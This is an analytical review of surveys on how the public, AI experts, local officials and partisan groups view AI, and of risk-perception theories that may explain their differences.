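Job loss is one of the public's greatest fears, but it is not on that list of main worries. Its absence may reflect the questions asked more than what executives think. Suppose a company installs software that lets 80 people do the work of 100. Its chief executive could truthfully report a gain in efficiency while the 20 people who lost their jobs truthfully report harm. If researchers ask the chief executive about efficiency and the staff about job security, they will find a wide gap even if both sides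 agree about what happened.

A fair comparison would ask executives and workers identical questions, such as whether their company will employ fewer people in five years and who will receive the money it saves. Who paid for the survey would also matter. A consultancy that sells advice on AI could ask executives how much they expect to gain but not what they expect to cut, and every number it published could still be accurate.

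Pew's company experts are a poor substitute for executives, since someone who presents a paper for a technology firm may not have a senior role there. Their answers suggest that some people who work in the industry lack confidence in it. Nearly four in ten had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 48% felt the same about the government's ability to regulate it.

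### Local officials

Hatz and colleagues surveyed elected US county, town and city officials, 524 in 2022 and 504 in 2023. CivicPulse, a nonprofit that polls officials for researchers, drew both samples at random. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so they offer a rare view of how officials reacted to its release.

Officials became much more pessimistic. In 2022, 37% expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be positive and 35% expected it to be negative. A year later, 22% expected a positive effect and 55% a negative one. The question was also part of an experiment, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but the public's concern rose sharply in the same period. Officials apparently became worried without understanding AI better than their voters did, since more than half said they did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about it.

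The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI also rose, from 56% to 74%. Among Republicans it went from 43% to 68%, and among Democrats from 75% to 84%. Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other causes, but the change shows that support for regulation among politicians can grow quickly, even in a party that is generally suspicious of it.

Democratic and Republican officials had similar expectations about most of AI's risks and benefits, but Democrats were consistently more supportive of regulation. An official can therefore believe a cautionary story's predictions and still reject its policy advice. In the combined samples, 80% of officials favoured stricter data privacy rules and 76% favoured retraining for workers, but 58% rejected a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.

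The officials' views fell between those of the experts and the public in Pew's surveys. Among the officials, 48% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their community by 2050, which is closer to the experts' 39% than to the public's 64%. They were closer to the public on the economy, with 38% expecting AI to make the US economy grow, while 69% of experts and 21% of the public expected a positive effect. These comparisons are loose because the questions, years and places differ, but they still give reason not to treat "the elite" as one group with one opinion.

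They are also weak evidence about Congress or the White House, and votes and public statements are a better guide to the views of national politicians. Local officials have different duties, and about seven in ten in this sample were born in 1965 or earlier. A majority (57%) thought their local government was unlikely to face decisions about AI in the next few years. That expectation has probably proved wrong, since local governments often have a say in whether a company can build a data center. Hatz and colleagues knew of only one earlier survey of US policymakers about AI, which asked 690 local officials mainly about uses such as self-driving cars and surgery.

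### Why experts are more hopeful

One explanation for the differences between experts and the public is that experts know more. In Pew Research Center's surveys, 98% of experts had used a chatbot, and 61% of those users had found it extremely or very helpful, compared with 33% of users among the public. Greater knowledge would explain why experts rate AI's abilities more highly and are more pessimistic about truck drivers' jobs. It doesn't explain why they are hopeful about the economy, which most machine-learning researchers have never studied. If knowledge generally reassured people, experts would also worry less than the public about elections, bias and false information, but they don't. Male and female experts also differed by 27 percentage points on whether AI would be good for the country, though both groups know the field. Some of that difference may arise because they study different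 parts of it, but that would mean experts' views depend on what they study as well as how much they know.

Many more Americans have tried chatbots since 2024, but the share who are more concerned than excited about AI has stayed at about half. This suggests that companies can't count on wider use to close the gap, though it is only a rough test of whether people will like AI once they get used to it. Familiarity may have reassured some people while bad news alarmed others.

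Self-interest is another possible explanation. Experts' careers depend on AI, and three-quarters of them expect to benefit from it personally. The clearest sign of self-interest is that experts who work for companies have more confidence in companies than university researchers do. But this comparison is imperfect because university researchers also have a stake, in grants and reputations, and many of them are students who hope to work in the field. Having a stake also doesn't prove bias. People who think AI will do a lot of good are more likely to choose a career in it, so their optimism may have come before their job. And if experts were only defending their interests, fewer of them would probably say that the government will regulate their field too little.

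A third explanation is that the two groups disagree about who will gain. An expert may expect AI to make the country more productive, while a cashier may expect it to make shops more productive by replacing cashiers. This explanation fits the gap in concern about job loss, which 56% of the public felt strongly, compared with 25% of experts. It might also help explain why women are less hopeful, since a woman who thinks AI's designers overlook people like her has a reason to expect fewer of the benefits. Among experts, only 27% of women thought that designers take women's views into account at least somewhat well, compared with 50% of men.

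But the pattern doesn't hold for race. In the public survey, 16% of Black adults and 36% of White adults thought designers took their own group's views into account. Yet the two groups were equally likely (15%) to expect AI to have a positive effect on the country, and Black adults were less likely to expect a negative one. The public also doubts that some of the gains will come. Only 17% thought AI was very likely to make humans more productive, though people could believe that and still expect the rich to keep the proceeds. The surveys did not include a question about who would receive the income from AI, which would have been the most direct test. Expectations about who gains probably explain more of the gap on jobs than of the gap on medical care, where the public was 40 points less hopeful about a benefit that nearly everyone could share.

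## Who is hopeful and who is worried

AI experts differ from the US public in their views of AI more than any demographic group within the public differs from the rest. Men and women are usually about ten points apart, as are people with and without degrees. Democrats used to worry about AI less than Republicans did, and adults under 30 less than older adults, but both differences have since reversed.

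*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports, by group, how 5,119 adults answered a Pew survey in February 2026. Raw differences between groups can mislead because traits overlap. Richer people are more likely to have degrees, for example, so a gap between rich and poor may really be a gap in education. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) addresses this problem with regression, which estimates how opinion varies with one trait among people who are alike on the others. It uses a May 2024 survey that asked 1,330 US adults about their worries, their support for developing AI, whether its benefits outweigh its risks, and its likely effects on areas such as jobs and health care. The sample came from an opt-in panel, though it matched the census on age, sex, education, region and race.

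A difference that disappears under such controls can still be real. If poorer people are less hopeful because they have had less schooling, controlling for schooling will remove the difference between income groups from the estimate, but poorer people will still be less hopeful.

### Sex, education, income and work

Men are twice as likely as women to expect AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years (22% and 11%), according to Gottfried and colleagues. Women are about twice as likely to expect AI to affect them negatively as positively, while men are evenly split. Palm and colleagues found that women scored about a third of a point lower than otherwise similar men on a seven-point scale of support for developing AI. Sex was the only demographic trait related to all four of the study's measures.

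Women's lower use of AI does not seem to be the main reason they are less hopeful about it than men. Two years ago, men were 11 points more likely than women to use chatbots. By February 2026, 50% of men and 47% of women used them, but women were still much less hopeful. Men are more likely to use chatbots daily (27% to 20%), so use could explain a little of the difference in hopefulness. Female experts are also less hopeful than male experts, which suggests that lack of experience is not the main cause.

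Education makes a similar difference. In a Fox News poll of 1,005 registered voters in November 2025, graduates were 10 points more likely than non-graduates to call AI good for society and 15 points more likely to call it good for their current job. In the regressions by Palm and colleagues, better-educated people were more supportive of AI and expected more good from it, but were no less worried about particular dangers such as scams and faked election recordings.

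Income matters less than it first appears to. In Pew's February survey, 34% of people with high family incomes expected AI to affect them positively, compared with 17% of those with low incomes. But once Palm and colleagues accounted for education, use of AI and other traits, income was unrelated to three of their four measures, and richer people were slightly more worried on the fourth. High earners are also far more likely to use chatbots (66% to 41%), which may partly explain their optimism.

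Asian Americans are the only large ethnic group in which more people expect to gain from AI than to lose from it (41% to 20%). Gottfried and colleagues found that Asian adults still stand out after accounting for sex, age, income and education.

There is little good evidence on whether views of AI differ by occupation. In the Fox News poll, 24% of voters in sales, real estate and finance were very or extremely concerned about losing their jobs to AI within five years, compared with 14% in education, but a poll of that size includes too few people in each industry for a ten-point gap to be reliable. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public preferences about AI rules, reports no significant differences between professional, clerical and manual workers after controlling for factors including how risky people think AI is.

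Broad occupational categories may hide differences in workers' risk of being replaced. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes a Minnesota truck driver who fears that self-driving trucks will take his job. A survey would probably class him as a manual worker along with plumbers, who have less reason to worry about being replaced soon.

### Trust in science and in institutions

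A person's view of science predicts their view of AI better than any of these traits, except perhaps whether they use AI. Palm and colleagues asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, whether science can overcome almost any problem or merely replaces old problems with new ones. People at opposite ends of the scale differed by about 1.3 points in their support for developing AI, nearly four times the difference between men and women.

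The pattern extends beyond the United States. In the preprint *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed provisional World Values Survey data from 24 countries, including Japan, Nigeria, Egypt and Peru. Among people who gave an opinion, 57% said AI was good for humanity. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict who held this view from their answers to other questions. The best predictor was the belief that science and technology make the world better. It appeared among the ten leading predictors at least some of the time in all 24 countries, while no other predictor did so in more than eight.

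Even so, the model is far from reliable. Given a randomly chosen person who thinks AI is good and another who thinks it is bad, it ranks them correctly about 77% of the time. Removing the question about science lowers this only to 75%, because other answers contain much of the same information.

Trust in institutions has no such consistent relationship with opinion. In the same model, trust in other people and confidence in social media went with favourable views of AI. But people who had more confidence in their government than others in their country did could be less favourable, other things being equal. Flanders and Nungsari suggest that people who trust the authorities may expect them to manage AI well, while those who think officials are corrupt may prefer a machine. Their data can't show how common either view is, because nobody asked respondents whether they wanted AI to replace a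 particular institution.

### How young Americans turned against AI

The share of adults under 30 who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026, while the share who are more excited than concerned fell from 25% to 11%. The table gives the percentage of each group who were more concerned than excited. The figures by age come from Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb*, and those by party from its *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

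| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ | Republicans | Democrats | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 | 45 | 31 | 37 |
| 2022 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 | 45 | 31 | 38 |
| 2023 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 | 59 | 46 | 52 |
| 2024 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 | 55 | 46 | 51 |
| 2025 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 | 50 | 51 | 50 |
| 2026 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 | 49 | 56 | 52 |

Every age group became more worried in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Most of the later change was among the young, whose concern rose by 16 points between 2024 and 2026, and among people aged 50 to 64, whose concern fell by nine. These changes largely cancelled out, so the national figure barely moved.

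Many young people must have changed their minds for the share of under-30s who are more concerned than excited about AI to rise from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026. New adults joining the age group can't explain much of the rise, because about seven in twelve of the under-30s in 2026 were already adults in 2021. If those people had stayed at 31%, about 89% of the rest, who were too young for the 2021 survey, would have to be more concerned than excited for the group to reach 55%.

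Whether young people are now the most worried depends on the question. They answer Pew's question about excitement and concern much as most older groups do, but 48% of them expect AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 35% of people aged 65 and over. Part of this 13-point gap exists because many older people are unsure. Among those who gave an opinion, the gap is about eight points. The change is so recent that the research literature does not yet reflect it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier studies, reports that younger people are more positive about AI and its uses.

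Fear for jobs is the best-supported explanation. Pew Research Center found that the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, while the share among all adults rose by seven points. Pew asked about the next 20 years, which covers much of a 22-year-old's career but little or none of a 60-year-old's. However, young people have only caught up with people aged 30 to 64 on this question, so pessimism about jobs doesn't explain why concern fell among people in their fifties and early sixties. The groups that Fox News picked out as most worried about their own jobs included voters aged 45 to 54 and men under 45, but not the youngest voters.

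Another possibility is that young people know AI's faults better because they use it more. About two-thirds of them use chatbots, compared with 23% of people aged 65 and over. Gottfried and colleagues found that 25% of under-30s think chatbots help their creativity and 20% think chatbots hurt it, a much closer split than in the country as a whole. But answers about productivity and relationships differed little by age, so disappointment with chatbots is probably a minor cause.

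Politics may also have contributed. Young Americans have tended to lean Democratic, and Democrats' concern also began to rise after 2024, so the two trends could partly be the same one. Figures by age within each party would show whether they are.

### The parties change places

In 2021 the share of people more concerned than excited about AI was 14 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By 2026 it was seven points higher among Democrats, at 56% to 49%. This also reverses the pattern in older research, which had found liberals more positive about AI than conservatives.

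The partisan gap is much wider on some questions. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call the risks of AI very serious. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, according to the AP-NORC poll in the Los Angeles Times.

One explanation is that voters are following their leaders. Few people have time to study AI policy. According to the theory of *elite cues*, in which "elite" means politicians rather than executives or experts, people instead move towards the positions of politicians they trust. They may also move away from politicians they dislike, so a Democrat who distrusts whatever President Trump promotes could turn against AI without a Democratic leader to follow. If the theory is right, voters should divide after politicians do, and the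 people who pay most attention to politics should move furthest. Voters' feelings about AI could also change while their expectations about it stay the same.

In Palm and colleagues' May 2024 survey, party had almost no relationship with opinion of AI after controls. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats also viewed AI companies similarly in Axios Harris polling that year, but divided after a new administration began to promote AI and remove rules. The newspaper probably exaggerates in saying that Democrats now have almost no favourable view of these companies, since 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year, compared with 44% of Republicans.

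Pew Research Center found that the change in concern about AI came mostly from people at the ideological extremes, who usually follow politics closely. Since 2023, concern has risen from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fallen by 14 points among conservative Republicans. The views of moderates in both parties have not changed significantly.

Republicans became less worried about AI between 2024 and 2026, but evidently not because they thought jobs were safer. The share who were more concerned than excited fell from 55% to 49%, while the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs hardly changed (70% and 68%). A signal from Trump that AI is good for the country would explain the change, but so would a growing belief that the US has to beat China.

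There are also reasons to doubt that people take their views on AI from politicians. Republican concern fell by four points between 2023 and August 2024, before Trump returned to office. Democrats became 17 points more likely to expect job losses, so they may have been responding to economic news rather than to politicians. Although Trump opposes slowing AI down, about half of Republicans still think it is moving too fast.

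Some of the partisan change may have little to do with AI. The share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose by 20 points between 2024 and 2026, to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. Voters often lose confidence in the government when the other party takes over. Cues from politicians probably explain part of the new gap, especially among conservatives. Researchers could test this better by describing the same AI policy to all participants in an experiment and telling only half that Trump supports it.

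### Does using AI change people's minds?

People who use AI tend to like it more. Palm and colleagues found that people with experience of a tool such as ChatGPT scored about 0.9 points higher on a seven-point scale of support for developing AI, even after controlling for education, sex and trust in science.

AI users' more favourable views could come from *learning*, in which using AI improves people's opinion of it, or *selection*, in which people who already like AI are more likely to try it. Selection certainly happens. About half of US adults don't use chatbots, and six in ten of those told Gottfried and colleagues that lack of interest was a major reason. Worries about privacy and accuracy came next. These people's opinion of AI is at least part of why they don't use it. About seven in ten of them think they are unlikely to start within a year.

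Panel data, which follow the same people over time, can help separate the effect of using AI from selection, meaning differences in who chooses to use it, because they show what each person thought before starting. An experiment can do this more cleanly. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) recruited 1,041 working-age people in the UK with ChatGPT accounts in July 2023. Everyone had to improve an email about a dispute at work, judge how persuasive two texts were, and answer questions about a difficult passage. The researchers randomly assigned about half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to, which rules out selection.

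Using ChatGPT made people 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to say that AI would benefit people like them or that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It made them 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of it. They were no more or less afraid of losing their jobs, but they became more supportive of government-funded training and placed themselves slightly further to the left. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that participants expected to benefit from AI themselves but thought other people would need help.

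The experiment shows that learning can happen, but not how long it lasts, because participants answered the questions within about half an hour. They had first done tasks that the researchers designed to show off what ChatGPT could do, whereas a translator who loses clients to a chatbot has a very different experience of AI. The sample also left out people who had never wanted an account. The researchers think complete beginners might react more strongly, though people who have avoided AI on principle might not.

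The effect may also differ between men and women. Using ChatGPT made men 10 points more likely to say that AI's benefits exceed its drawbacks, but women only about one point more likely. The sample included too few women to rule out chance. If the difference is real, it could help explain why women are still less hopeful than men, even though nearly as many women now use chatbots.

AI experts are about as likely as the public to worry that there will be too little regulation of AI, so greater use of AI does not necessarily reduce demand for regulation.

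The effects of knowing about AI are less clear than those of using it. Palm and colleagues cite German research in which people who knew more about AI saw more benefits and lower risks. But Tully, Longoni and Appel found that people with lower AI literacy were more receptive to AI. The findings may be compatible, since someone can be keen to try a product that seems magical without having thought about its effects on society.

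In Pew's February survey, 20% of people who had heard a lot about AI expected it to be good for society, compared with 13% of those who had heard a little. Similar shares of the two groups expected it to be bad (39% and 41%). The group that had heard a lot had more optimists mainly because fewer of them were unsure. Hearing about AI is a crude measure of knowledge, since a person can read about it every day without learning how it works.

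A country doesn't have to become more hopeful about AI as use spreads, even if use makes people more favourable. In an invented country of 1,000 adults, for example, 300 use AI at first, and 60% of them are favourable. Another 200 are about to start, and 50% of them are favourable. The other 500 never use it, and 30% of them are favourable. In total, 430 people, or 43% of the country, are favourable.

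Suppose that over the next year, bad news about AI lowers support by five points in every group, while starting to use AI raises it by ten. Support rises from 50% to 55% among new users, but falls from 60% to 55% among existing users and from 30% to 25% among non-users. National support drops from 43% to 40%, even though more people use AI and the new users have become more favourable. A poll at the end of the year would find users 30 points more favourable than non-users, but only ten of those points come from using AI. The other 20 were there before anyone started using it.

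## Theories of risk perception and how well they fit AI

For about fifty years, researchers have studied why people fear some technologies and accept others that do more damage. They based their theories on hazards such as nuclear power, pesticides and guns. Five of the theories make predictions about AI, and each traces fear to a different source: the hazard itself, a gut feeling about it, the values of the person judging it, the people who manage it, or the way news of it spreads. (Terror management theory, about reactions to reminders of death, and exponential growth bias, the habit of underestimating compound growth, matter more for particular messages.) Most of the AI evidence is correlational, so it can rarely confirm the mechanism a theory proposes.

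### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the 1970s Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues asked people to rate the riskiness of activities and technologies, from bicycles to pesticides, along with qualities of each danger, such as whether those exposed had chosen it and how well science understood it. This approach became known as the *psychometric paradigm*. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic showed that most of these qualities can be grouped into two factors. *Dread* is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, catastrophic and unfair to its victims. *Unfamiliarity* is high when a hazard is new, hard to observe and slow to show its effects. The more dread a hazard aroused, the riskier the public thought it and the more strictly people wanted governments to regulate it. Experts' ratings instead followed the number of deaths each hazard caused per year.

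If this account fits AI, people should object most to uses that could kill and that nobody controls. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) found this pattern in *Beyond Killer Robots*. Early in 2026 they asked 9,000 internet users in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, which differed in whether they involved lethal force and in how much the system decided by itself. In every country, the least popular was a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. On a scale from 1 to 7, Americans gave it 4.31 on average, compared with 5.22 for analysing satellite images. Removing human oversight also reduced support more when the system was lethal than when it was not. But 4.31 is slightly above the middle of the scale, so dread reduced support without turning the average American respondent against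 the weapon.

Outside the military, the public has made fewer distinctions. For *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2023), O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 3,524 US adults from an online panel in spring 2021. They gave the same questions to 425 people, mostly technology workers, who had just taken an AI course in an online master's programme. Respondents read short arguments for and against using AI in predictive policing, automating work, medical diagnosis, self-driving cars, personalised recommendations and weapons. Public support was similar for all six uses, although people wanted more government regulation of weapons and predictive policing. The technology workers overwhelmingly favoured AI for diagnosis, driving and automating work but were wary of the other three. Perhaps AI was still too unfamiliar in 2021 for most people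 to have separate opinions about each use.

The part of the theory about unfamiliarity fits AI less well. It implies that worry should fade as people get used to AI, which has not happened in the United States. Slovic's explanation of how experts judge risk also does not obviously apply to AI, because there is no agreed annual death toll that experts could know and the public could not.

In psychometric studies, researchers usually average people's ratings and then compare hazards. This helps explain why AI weapons worry people more than AI diagnosis, but not why one person worries about AI more than another.

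### One feeling behind two judgements

Alhakami and Slovic (1994) found that people who thought a technology very beneficial tended to think it safe, and that this pattern was tied to whether they felt the technology was good or bad overall. One might instead expect risk and benefit to go together, since dangerous technologies often survive because they are useful. The proposed explanation is the *affect heuristic*, in which people judge both risk and benefit from their general feeling about the technology.

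Melissa Finucane and colleagues (2000) tested how people's judgments of risk and benefit are linked. When people had to answer quickly, their judgments of the two moved in opposite directions even more strongly. In another experiment, telling people that a technology such as nuclear power had high benefits tended to lower their estimates of its risk, though the text they read gave no information about risk.

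For AI, this would mean that messages about benefits also reduce fear of the risks. A story about cures, for example, should make people less afraid of losing control of AI, even though cures have no bearing on control. The British experiment with ChatGPT fits this well. Using ChatGPT for office tasks made people more hopeful about AI and less afraid of it, though tasks like improving an email teach people little about threats to humanity.

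Jungherr and colleagues measured the perceived benefits and risks of AI on separate scales, because someone may think AI is both very useful and very dangerous. The benefit scale included economic growth and better government planning. The risk scale included unemployment and loss of control over people's lives. On these scales, which ran from 1 to 7, Americans averaged 4.55 for benefits and 5.30 for risks, Germans 4.25 and 4.91, and Taiwanese 5.00 and 5.12.

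These averages can't show whether the affect heuristic holds for AI. The heuristic predicts that people who see more benefit will see less risk, so testing it requires comparing the two ratings across individuals. If one person rates benefits 6 and risks 5, while another rates benefits 5 and risks 6, both see a lot of each, but the one who sees more benefit still sees less risk.

The results on military AI fit the theory less well. People who scored one standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread) higher on perceived benefits were 0.63 standard deviations more supportive of military AI, other things being equal. People who saw more risk were also more supportive, by 0.13 standard deviations. The researchers had registered the opposite prediction before collecting the data. The link was no weaker for the fully autonomous weapon.

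Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people want their own army to have AI because they fear it in the hands of others. Or people may score high on risk because they think AI is powerful, which would also make it seem useful to an army. A third possibility is that some people readily agree with survey statements. Because agreement raised scores on both the benefit and risk scales, these people would appear to see more of each, and they might also rate military uses as more appropriate. Including statements with the opposite meaning would help rule this out.

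### Weighing benefit against risk

A simple model treats a person's overall judgement of an AI use as a sum:

overall value = a + b × benefit − c × risk

Here *a* is the starting point, *b* is the weight a person gives to benefit, and *c* is the weight they give to risk. In their study of 71 AI scenarios, Philipp Brauner and colleagues estimated these weights for 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts. Participants rated scenarios for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. The public gave risk about half as much weight as benefit, and experts gave it about a third as much.

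Only the ratio between the weights matters for whether a message raises or lowers overall value, so *b* can be set to 1 for both groups. That makes *c* 0.5 for the public and about 0.33 for experts. Now imagine a news report about a system that designs new medicines and could also design new poisons. Suppose that on a 100-point scale, it raises everyone's estimate of benefit by 10 points and of risk by 25:

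- Public: 10 − (0.5 × 25) = −2.5
- Experts: 10 − (0.33 × 25) = about +1.7

The report makes the public like the system less and experts like it more, even though both groups learned the same things from it. This happens whenever a message adds between two and three points of perceived risk for each point of perceived benefit. A reassuring message that lowers perceived risk by 10 points raises the public's overall judgement by 5 points and the experts' by about 3.3, if both groups give benefit the same weight.

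Pew also found that experts are more hopeful about AI than the public, and this gap may come more from how the two groups rate benefit and risk than from how they weight them. Suppose the public rates AI at 50 for benefit and 60 for risk and gives risk half the weight of benefit, while experts rate it at 65 and 45 and give risk a third of the weight. With *a* at zero, the public's overall value is 50 − 30 = 20, and the experts' is 65 − 15 = 50. If the public kept its ratings but adopted the experts' weights, its value would be 50 − 20 = 30. In this invented case, the weights account for 10 points of the 30-point gap and the ratings for the other 20. Evidence could change the ratings, but it is less clear what would change the weights, which may reflect how much harm people will accept in exchange for a gain.

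The affect heuristic poses a problem for the model. If people rate AI as beneficial because they already feel good about it, *b* partly measures that feeling, and they may not be weighing benefit against risk at all. A message about benefit would also change perceived risk. If each extra point of perceived benefit lowers perceived risk by 0.4 points, a message that adds one point of benefit would raise the public's overall value by 1 + (0.5 × 0.4) = 1.2 points, not 1. If news of AI's power makes it seem both more useful and more dangerous, the second term is negative and the message achieves less than its sponsor expects.

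### Liking AI and wanting rules for it

A favourable view of AI is a weak predictor of whether someone wants it regulated. O’Shaughnessy and colleagues examined this with a *structural equation model*, in which researchers specify which variables could affect which others, and a computer estimates the strengths of those links that best reproduce the pattern of answers. In their model, people's backgrounds and values could affect how much they thought AI would benefit them and society, which could in turn affect whether they thought AI should be used, whether it should be "carefully managed", and whether the government should regulate it. Backgrounds and values could also affect these three opinions directly. The researchers fitted the model only to the public's answers because the sample of technology workers was too small.

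People who expected benefits from AI were much more willing to see it used, but their expectations had little to do with their views on governance. When the researchers removed the links from expected benefit to the three outcomes, the share of variation their model explained in support for careful management fell only from 23.5% to 22.0%. For government regulation, it fell from 20.1% to 19.0%.

Technology workers showed a similar pattern. They were 1.17 points more supportive of using AI than the public on a five-point scale, but their support for government regulation was practically the same. Doubts about AI also did not reliably lead people to want rules. Older and more conservative Americans were less supportive of both using AI and regulating it, while people with high incomes were more supportive of both.

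This suggests that talk of cures may not weaken demand for regulation. But the data come from 2021, before ChatGPT, and the direction of causation is an assumption. In the British experiment, using ChatGPT reduced demand for limits on AI. That need not contradict the American result, because the drop in perceived threat may have been responsible more than the rise in perceived benefit.

### Values and group identity

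Dan Kahan's theory of *cultural cognition* holds that people with different values disagree about facts because they judge evidence in ways that protect their standing among those who share their values. It builds on the work of the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. Individualists, who want people to look after themselves without interference, tend to dismiss claims that commerce is dangerous, because accepting them would justify regulation. Egalitarians, who want less inequality of wealth and power, find such claims easier to believe.

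White men worry less than other people about many dangers. In a 2007 study of 1,800 Americans, Kahan and colleagues found that this unusually low concern was concentrated among white men with individualist and hierarchical values. In a later experiment on nanotechnology, people with opposing values disagreed more after the researchers gave them balanced information about its risks and benefits.

The theory therefore predicts that individualists will support AI, that egalitarians will resist it, and that learning more about it will divide them. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues used part of Kahan's questionnaire and found that individualists were more supportive, as predicted. Egalitarians were also more supportive, contrary to the usual pattern for new technologies. The researchers suggest that egalitarians may expect automated systems to weaken hierarchies they consider harmful.

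Including the effects of people's values in the model raised the share of variation it explained in how much they expected AI to benefit them personally from 13% to 27%. But one of the four values was scepticism about technology, which the researchers measured with statements such as "I feel uncomfortable about new technologies". People who agree with this unsurprisingly expect less from AI.

The result for egalitarians could also be partly an effect of the questionnaire. In pilot surveys, scales that included negatively worded statements were unreliable, so the researchers kept only positively worded ones. Someone who tends to agree with any statement would then score as both individualist and egalitarian. They would also score as risk-averse, which could help explain the unexpected finding that people who avoided risks in everyday life were more supportive of AI. Removing the least attentive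 respondents changed little, but people who read the statements carefully may still tend to agree with them.

Some evidence from Germany suggests that politics matters there too. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 randomly selected people, using a Bayesian network, which maps how the probability of one answer depends on others. Whether people wanted legal requirements for AI depended strongly on their political leanings and on whether they thought the European Union's planned rules were too strict, too weak or about right. However, the survey recorded which parties people intended to vote for, which is not the same as their view of how society should be organised.

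It is harder to explain why Democrats have overtaken Republicans as the more worried party in the United States, because deep values rarely change that fast. Kahan's theory can account for the reversal if people came to associate AI with something different, such as a Republican president's agenda. But in that case, the theory can't predict who will fear AI until we know what people associate it with, and cues from politicians would explain much of the reversal.

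### Trust in the people in charge

Most people cannot check whether an AI system is safe, so they may judge it by how much they trust those who build and regulate it. Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich (2000) found that trust was correlated with lower perceived risk and higher perceived benefit, mainly for hazards that people knew little about. Most of the public knows little about AI, so trust in AI companies should make people less worried and less interested in restrictions. Trust in government could either increase or reduce support for restrictions, since a competent regulator makes AI seem safer but also makes new rules seem worth having.

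Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, tested these ideas on 1,099 US adults, using data from the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which recruited from online panels to match the census. Respondents said how far they supported slowing AI development and gave their views on banning some of it, including AI smarter than humans and the data centers needed to train it. The researchers first estimated how support varied with trust, holding constant traits such as age, income and politics. They then added perceived risk to the analysis, measured as the average of four answers about harm to oneself, the country and future generations, and about human extinction.

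The table shows how many standard deviations support rises or falls when a predictor rises by one, with the others held constant.

| Predictor | Slowing AI, risk left out | Slowing AI, risk included | Bans, risk left out | Bans, risk included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (could be chance) |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
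| Perceived risk | | 0.49 | | 0.59 |

Perceived risk was the strongest predictor by far. Adding it raised the share of variation explained from 28% to 46% for views on slowing AI, and from 20% to 46% for views on bans. With perceived risk included, trust in companies no longer predicted opposition to bans. Trusting the companies may make people think AI is safer, so that a ban seems unnecessary. But the results would look the same if people who already feared AI came to distrust the companies building it, and a survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

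People who said they trusted governments were somewhat less likely to want AI slowed down (a correlation of −0.28), because they usually trusted companies and AI systems too. Trust in government goes with support for restraint only when trust in companies and AI is held constant. The positive figures in the table also rest on a measure that mostly asked whether governments are able to regulate AI. When Bullock and colleagues used only the trust question, the figure for slowing AI, with risk left out, fell from 0.23 to 0.09, so people may care more about whether rules would work than about whether officials mean well.

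These results also help with the puzzle about regulation. Perceived benefit barely predicted support for governing AI in 2021, while perceived risk strongly predicted support for restraint in 2023. Perhaps people decide whether to use AI mainly by its benefits and whether to restrict it mainly by its risks. If so, the value equation needs a second version for restriction that gives risk most of the weight. But the comparison is shaky because O'Shaughnessy and colleagues did not measure perceived risk, Bullock and colleagues did not measure perceived benefit, and a ban on AI smarter than humans goes much further than regulation in general.

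### How concern spreads

A hazard can cause little damage and still change an industry. Roger Kasperson and colleagues (1988) proposed the *social amplification of risk* to explain why. When something goes wrong, journalists, campaigners, officials and friends pass on the news, and each selects and interprets it, which can make the danger seem larger or smaller. People then act on what they have heard, by avoiding a product or demanding a law, and their reaction becomes news too. This is how a nuclear accident can damage the prospects of reactors far from the one that failed.

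The 1988 article was mostly a framework. A later study of 128 hazard events by Ortwin Renn and colleagues (1992) found that public perceptions and reactions were more closely related to how many people were exposed to a danger than to how much harm it did. An incident that hurts nobody can still alarm people who realise it could have happened to them.

This suggests that concern about AI will rise suddenly and follow publicity more closely than actual harm. The jump in American concern in 2023 may be an example, though the arrival of ChatGPT could also explain it. In the AIMS data, people who more often encountered AI or stories about it were slightly less likely to support slowing it down. This is weak evidence against the idea that coverage simply makes people more afraid, because the measure combined exposure to AI with exposure to stories about it, and the two might have opposite effects.

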